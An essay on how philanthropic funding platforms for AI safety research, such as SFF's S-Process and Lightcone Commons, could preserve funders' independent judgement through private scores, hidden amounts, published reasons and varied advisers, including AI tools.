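For example, suppose a grant for a new line of research costs $50,000 and produces work worth $100,000 if the approach is sound and nothing if it isn't. After a disappointing first study, the chance that the approach is sound is 45%. A grant for a second study would lose $5,000 on average, so a funder who considers only that grant declines. But if the second study would settle whether the approach is sound, it would be worth another $225,000 on average, because ten later funders could gain $50,000 each if the approach is sound.

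A vague report could keep the research going. Suppose the first team reports "mixed results" whether its study leaves the chance of success at 45% or 57%. If the two outcomes are equally common, readers will put the chance at 51%, and the next funder will pay.

But this is a poor reason to hide results from philanthropic funders. The vague report is useful only because the next funder ignores what others would learn from the second study. Someone who wants the whole field to succeed would fund that study at 45%, even knowing the true result. A platform could ask funders to estimate separately how likely a project is to succeed and how much others would learn from it. In Smirnov and Starkov's model, the vagueness also does lasting harm because nobody can recover the details later. A platform, unlike a passing customer, could keep the details and publish them after the next decision.

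### Private scores and hidden amounts

The simplest way to protect independent judgement is to ask funders for a private score before they see anyone else's. The medical school reviewers often changed their scores after seeing other people's, so a platform should keep both the first and revised scores.

Private scores take a lot of time because several people have to investigate the same project. If five people each spent an hour on each of 200 applications, they would need 1,000 hours. Two people per application would need 400 hours. At the earlier rates, at least one of the two would recognise a good unusual project 51% of the time. A platform could assign the pairs at random so that reviewers don't all read the same few famous applicants' proposals.

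Making gifts visible can also change what the first givers do. Burtch, Ghose and Wattal (2014), in *The Hidden Cost of Accommodating Crowdfunder Privacy Preferences*, tested this on one of the largest reward crowdfunding sites. Contributors could hide either their name or the amount from other visitors, and the site normally asked whether they wanted to just before they paid. In a 14-day experiment covering 128,701 visitors, the site moved the question to after payment for about half of them. The share of contributions with a hidden name or amount fell from about 47% to 21%.

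Moving the question raised the probability of a contribution by 4.9%, perhaps because the question had made people worry about privacy. The change also reduced the average contribution by $5.81. Overall, the site raised about $3.55 more per visitor, and its operator made the change permanent.

Gifts were also about 21% closer to their campaign's average, and very large and very small ones became rarer. Burtch and colleagues think people who expected an audience tried not to stand out. The effect was stronger for campaigns on sensitive subjects such as politics and religion, which supports this explanation. Some of the change could instead have come from the extra contributors, who may have given ordinary amounts.

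If regrantors react the same way, publishing amounts will make them seem to agree more than they do. The experiment didn't test whether hiding a gift stops the next person from copying it, but it did produce some evidence that people look at earlier gifts. The researchers examined the browsing of roughly 145,000 visitors, and nearly 30% had the list of contributors open just before they left the campaign page or went to pay.

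A platform could hide amounts until every funder has decided, then publish them. Later funders would have nothing to copy, but early funders would still know their gifts would become public and might feel pressure to conform. To reduce that pressure, the platform could publish the amounts without names and let donors see the full record of any regrantor they had entrusted with money.

Delayed disclosure also makes it harder to share costs. Two funders who can't see each other's plans may both offer a project all the money it needs, or each may expect the other to pay. A founder also can't use an early grant to attract more money, and the Kickstarter experiments suggest that early grants can help substantially with this. It would be better for funders to tell a neutral organiser privately what they would pay, so that the organiser could divide the cost fairly.

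### Publishing reasons and refusals

Published reasons let later funders check an argument instead of relying on an earlier funder's reputation. They are most useful when they separate what the funder learned firsthand from what the funder heard from others. Kidd's write-up on Timaeus did this quite well.

Publishing reasons matters even more for refusals than for grants. In the earlier example, four refusals lowered the chance that a project was good from 75% to 52%, but only because all four funders had investigated it. If they had never opened the proposal, the chance would have stayed at 75%. A list of refusals without reasons would mislead people, so a platform could show whether each funder hadn't read the proposal, had found a problem, had run out of money or expected somebody else to pay.

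Published refusals could count against applicants for years. In the Dutch grant study, applicants who narrowly missed funding often stopped applying, and a public rejection might discourage them further. Funders might also soften their criticism if everyone could read it. One compromise is to show criticism to other funders only after they have submitted their first scores, and to let applicants reply. The public could see totals without names, such as "three people investigated and one recommended funding".

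### How the S-process combines judgements

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Jaan Tallinn finances, uses a system that doesn't require its advisers to agree. The system is called the S-Process, and the "S" stands for simulation (*S-Process for making grant recommendations*). For each round, the funders choose four to twelve advisers, called Recommenders, to read the applications.

For each project, each Recommender draws a curve showing how much good another dollar would do once the project has received a given amount. The Recommenders then discuss the applications and revise their curves. Tallinn draws similar curves for the Recommenders, and these determine how much of his money each one directs. In a simulation, the Recommenders then take turns giving money to whichever project they now value most. Tallinn sees the result and has the final say.

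Suppose two Recommenders, Ana and Ben, have $100,000 each. Ana thinks the best use of her first $80,000 is an unusual project that Ben considers worthless. The project still gets $80,000. If Ben also wanted it to have $80,000, each would pay $40,000 and have $60,000 left for other projects. The system therefore favours projects that at least one Recommender is excited about, according to a summary of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*.

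In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had 12 Recommenders, with six on the main panel, three on a panel focused on freedom, and three on a panel focused on fairness. It also created a simulated Recommender by averaging everyone's curves. Together they recommended $34.33 million. The table shows how much four organisations received from each source, according to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

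| Organisation | Main panel | Freedom panel | Fairness panel | Average of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 |
| METR, which evaluates AI models | $192,000 | $265,000 | $15,000 | $76,000 |
| Timaeus | $80,000 | $195,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Of the 88 recommendations on the list, 33 received money from only one of the three panels and nine received money from all three. This suggests that the process preserves a lot of disagreement. But a panel that gave nothing to a project didn't necessarily dislike it. The panels had different aims and budgets, and one may have given nothing because another was already paying enough.

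In the S-process, one mistaken Recommender is enough to get a harmful project funded if Tallinn doesn't step in. This is the weakness that Bostrom and colleagues describe. Ben can try to persuade Ana that a project she supports is harmful, but his low opinion of it doesn't reduce what she gives.

The discussions also let participants copy one another or free-ride. Ben may raise his estimate of Ana's project because he trusts her. If he already likes it, he may pretend not to, so that she pays the full $80,000 and he saves $40,000. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has taken part in SFF's process four times, says in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that people can game the system somewhat, but that it would be obvious. This may be true of a small group who know one another and hope SFF will invite them back, but it is less likely to be true if many strangers join.

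Lack of time may be a bigger threat to independent judgement. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 round had over 200 applications and that SFF expected Recommenders to spend about 30 hours on it. That is about nine minutes per application, before any meetings. He spent longer, sometimes several times as long, and still felt short of time. Recommenders this short of time have to rely on reputations and on one another's notes.

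### Rewarding people for going first

SFF also gives budgets to about 40 people, called Speculators, who can make quick grants before a round ends. Most applications need one of these grants to enter the round. The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* says over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one.

Having many Speculators gives unusual projects a good chance of finding a supporter. If 40 Speculators decided independently, and each had only a 5% chance of reading and liking an application, at least one would support it 87% of the time. However, SFF expects Speculators to tell each other about their decisions, so some may copy a colleague or leave the project to someone else.

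Speculators who choose well get more money to grant. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gives the example of Alice, who has a budget of $200,000 and grants $50,000 to an institute. In the next round, the Recommenders judge that her grant did as much good as $33,000 would have if every dollar had been as valuable as the round's best dollar. If Tallinn has chosen to pay three dollars for each dollar of value, Alice's budget grows by $99,000, from the remaining $150,000 to $249,000. She never receives any of the money herself.

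This rewards Alice for acting early, but not for disagreeing with the Recommenders. If she backs a project that they value at only $12,500, she gets $37,500 back and her budget shrinks by $12,500, even if the project later proves excellent. She can protect her budget by guessing what the Recommenders will like.

SFF removes a Speculator's own opinion from the calculation if they are also a Recommender. But five of the nine people SFF named as Recommenders in 2025 also appear on its public list of Speculators. SFF could reward independent judgement better by paying back part of a budget after the round and the rest a few years later, when outside judges could assess the work. Speculators would then have some reason to back a good project that the Recommenders were likely to miss.

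### Sharing the bill on Lightcone Commons

In 2026, Oliver Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, which opens a version of the S-process to many more funders. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with a new round every three months. According to the site, the first round's grants have since been decided.

Evaluators rank the projects they would fund and say how much each should get. Funders can make their own list, let one or more evaluators direct their money, or do both. When several funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round.

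Suppose one funder is giving away $3 million and wants a project to have $100,000. Another is giving away $1 million and wants it to have $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, so the larger funder pays $75,000 and the smaller one pays $25,000. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

Having all funders pay at the same time under a fixed rule deals with much of the problem of "funder chicken". Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* argues that charitable funders want to go last so that they can save their money for projects that only they care about. Under this arrangement, they gain nothing by waiting, but they can still gain by hiding their interest in a project that others are sure to fund.

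The platform does much less to prevent copying. Funders can see all the applications and almost all the evaluations before they commit any money. Evaluators can limit who reads their comments on a project, but by default all funders and evaluators can see each evaluator's ranking of the projects. If one funder changes their plans at the end, the others can change theirs too, and the round closes only when everyone has approved their own grants. This helps people correct mistakes and share costs, but an early ranking by a respected evaluator could influence everybody else.

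Funders also save a lot of time by deferring. Habryka suggests spending about 50 hours to choose projects directly, or about ten to choose an evaluator. Funders who already have an evaluator they trust may need only two or three. For a busy donor who knows little about alignment, following an expert is probably wise. But if five donors follow the same expert, a good unusual project again has a 30% chance of being funded, compared with 83% if they follow five experts who judge independently.

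The platform pays evaluators 2% of the money that follows their advice, so an evaluator who directs $5 million would earn $100,000. That gives evaluators a good reason to investigate carefully, but also a reason to recommend what donors already like. Habryka tries to reduce the pressure on evaluators by letting them stay in their own field, ignore other applications, and skip meetings. Someone with an unusual view can therefore keep working alone, though Habryka expects donors to trust such a person less.

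No funder or evaluator can stop another from making a grant. This is a sensible default because a veto would block many safe projects. But when an evaluator has marked a project as dangerous, the platform could ask funders to wait for a second independent opinion.

A more open record may cause problems in later rounds. Habryka plans to show evaluators comments from earlier rounds about organisations that apply again. These comments can save time and expose dishonest applicants, but they can also lead evaluators to repeat a mistaken rejection even after the project has changed. Evaluators should therefore read the new application before the old comments.

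### Shared advisers and AI models

Hiding gifts doesn't make funders independent if they get their opinions from the same people, because they can still make the same mistake. Suppose three of five funders ask the same adviser and the other two decide for themselves. That leaves three separate judgements instead of five, which lowers a good unusual project's chance of being funded from 83% to 66%.

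Such overlaps are common in alignment funding. Tallinn finances SFF and was one of the biggest funders in Lightcone Commons' first round. Mowshowitz has advised SFF and agreed to be an evaluator on the new platform. The Long Term Future Fund, which makes many small AI safety grants, planned to contribute about $2 million to the first round. The *EA Funds organisational update* describes how Open Philanthropy had earlier supplied a substantial part of the fund's budget and employed its chair, so grants from both funders at that time may not have been independent endorsements.

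Mowshowitz warns that new donors may give large sums to cautious regranting organisations that "make correlated mistakes". Lightcone Commons could reduce this risk by attracting evaluators with different views, or increase it if most new donors choose the same two or three well-known people. For each grant, the platform could report how many funders had paid and how many people had investigated the project before seeing anyone else's opinion.

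AI models could become the most widely shared source of advice for evaluators. Habryka promises evaluators AI tools and a generous budget for using them, and SFF already used such tools in its 2026 round. An evaluator with nine minutes per application could use them to check the proposed budget and find earlier work on the same idea, leaving more time to think about whether the research is any good.

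Good unusual projects are more likely to go unfunded when all evaluators use the same model to decide which applications to read. Suppose five evaluators read only the applications that a model recommends, the model recommends half of all good unusual projects, and each evaluator supports 30% of the ones they read. If all five use the same model's recommendations, a given project has a 42% chance of support from at least one evaluator. If they use five models whose errors are unrelated, the chance is 56%. With real models, the chance is probably somewhere in between, because developers train them on much of the same text, which may give them similar blind spots.

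An AI model that assesses projects may also copy earlier funders' public decisions, as one forecasting model copied market prices. If the model knows that Hubinger has funded a project, its favourable assessment may add no information to his. Platforms could withhold the names of earlier funders from the model, although it may still recognise a famous applicant. They could also ask evaluators to write their own verdict before they read the model's.

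### What to reveal at each stage

For most speculative projects, a platform could first show two or three randomly chosen evaluators the proposal and any factual checks, but no earlier grants or opinions. Each evaluator would record a score, their main reason and their biggest doubt. They would then read one another's reasons and revise their scores, and the platform would keep both sets of scores.

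Funders would then see the reasons and the spread of scores, and privately state the most they would pay. They would see names and amounts only after the platform had divided the cost. One enthusiastic funder could still support a harmless project that was unlikely to succeed, while a potentially dangerous project would need two people who had each come to favour it before talking to each other. Urgent projects would need an exception. Timaeus, for example, asked Kidd for money within a week. A small early grant could keep such a project going while others examined it, as long as the page described the grant as a stopgap and not an endorsement.

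A platform with 200 applications could test part of this in one round. It could show evaluators the earlier grants before they gave their first scores on 100 randomly chosen applications, and after they gave them on the other 100. Suppose at least one evaluator strongly supported 45% of the projects in the first group and 65% in the second. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance, though a test of this size would probably miss a gap of ten percentage points. To find out whether the extra projects were worth funding, the platform would also have to follow them for several years, along with some projects it had turned down.
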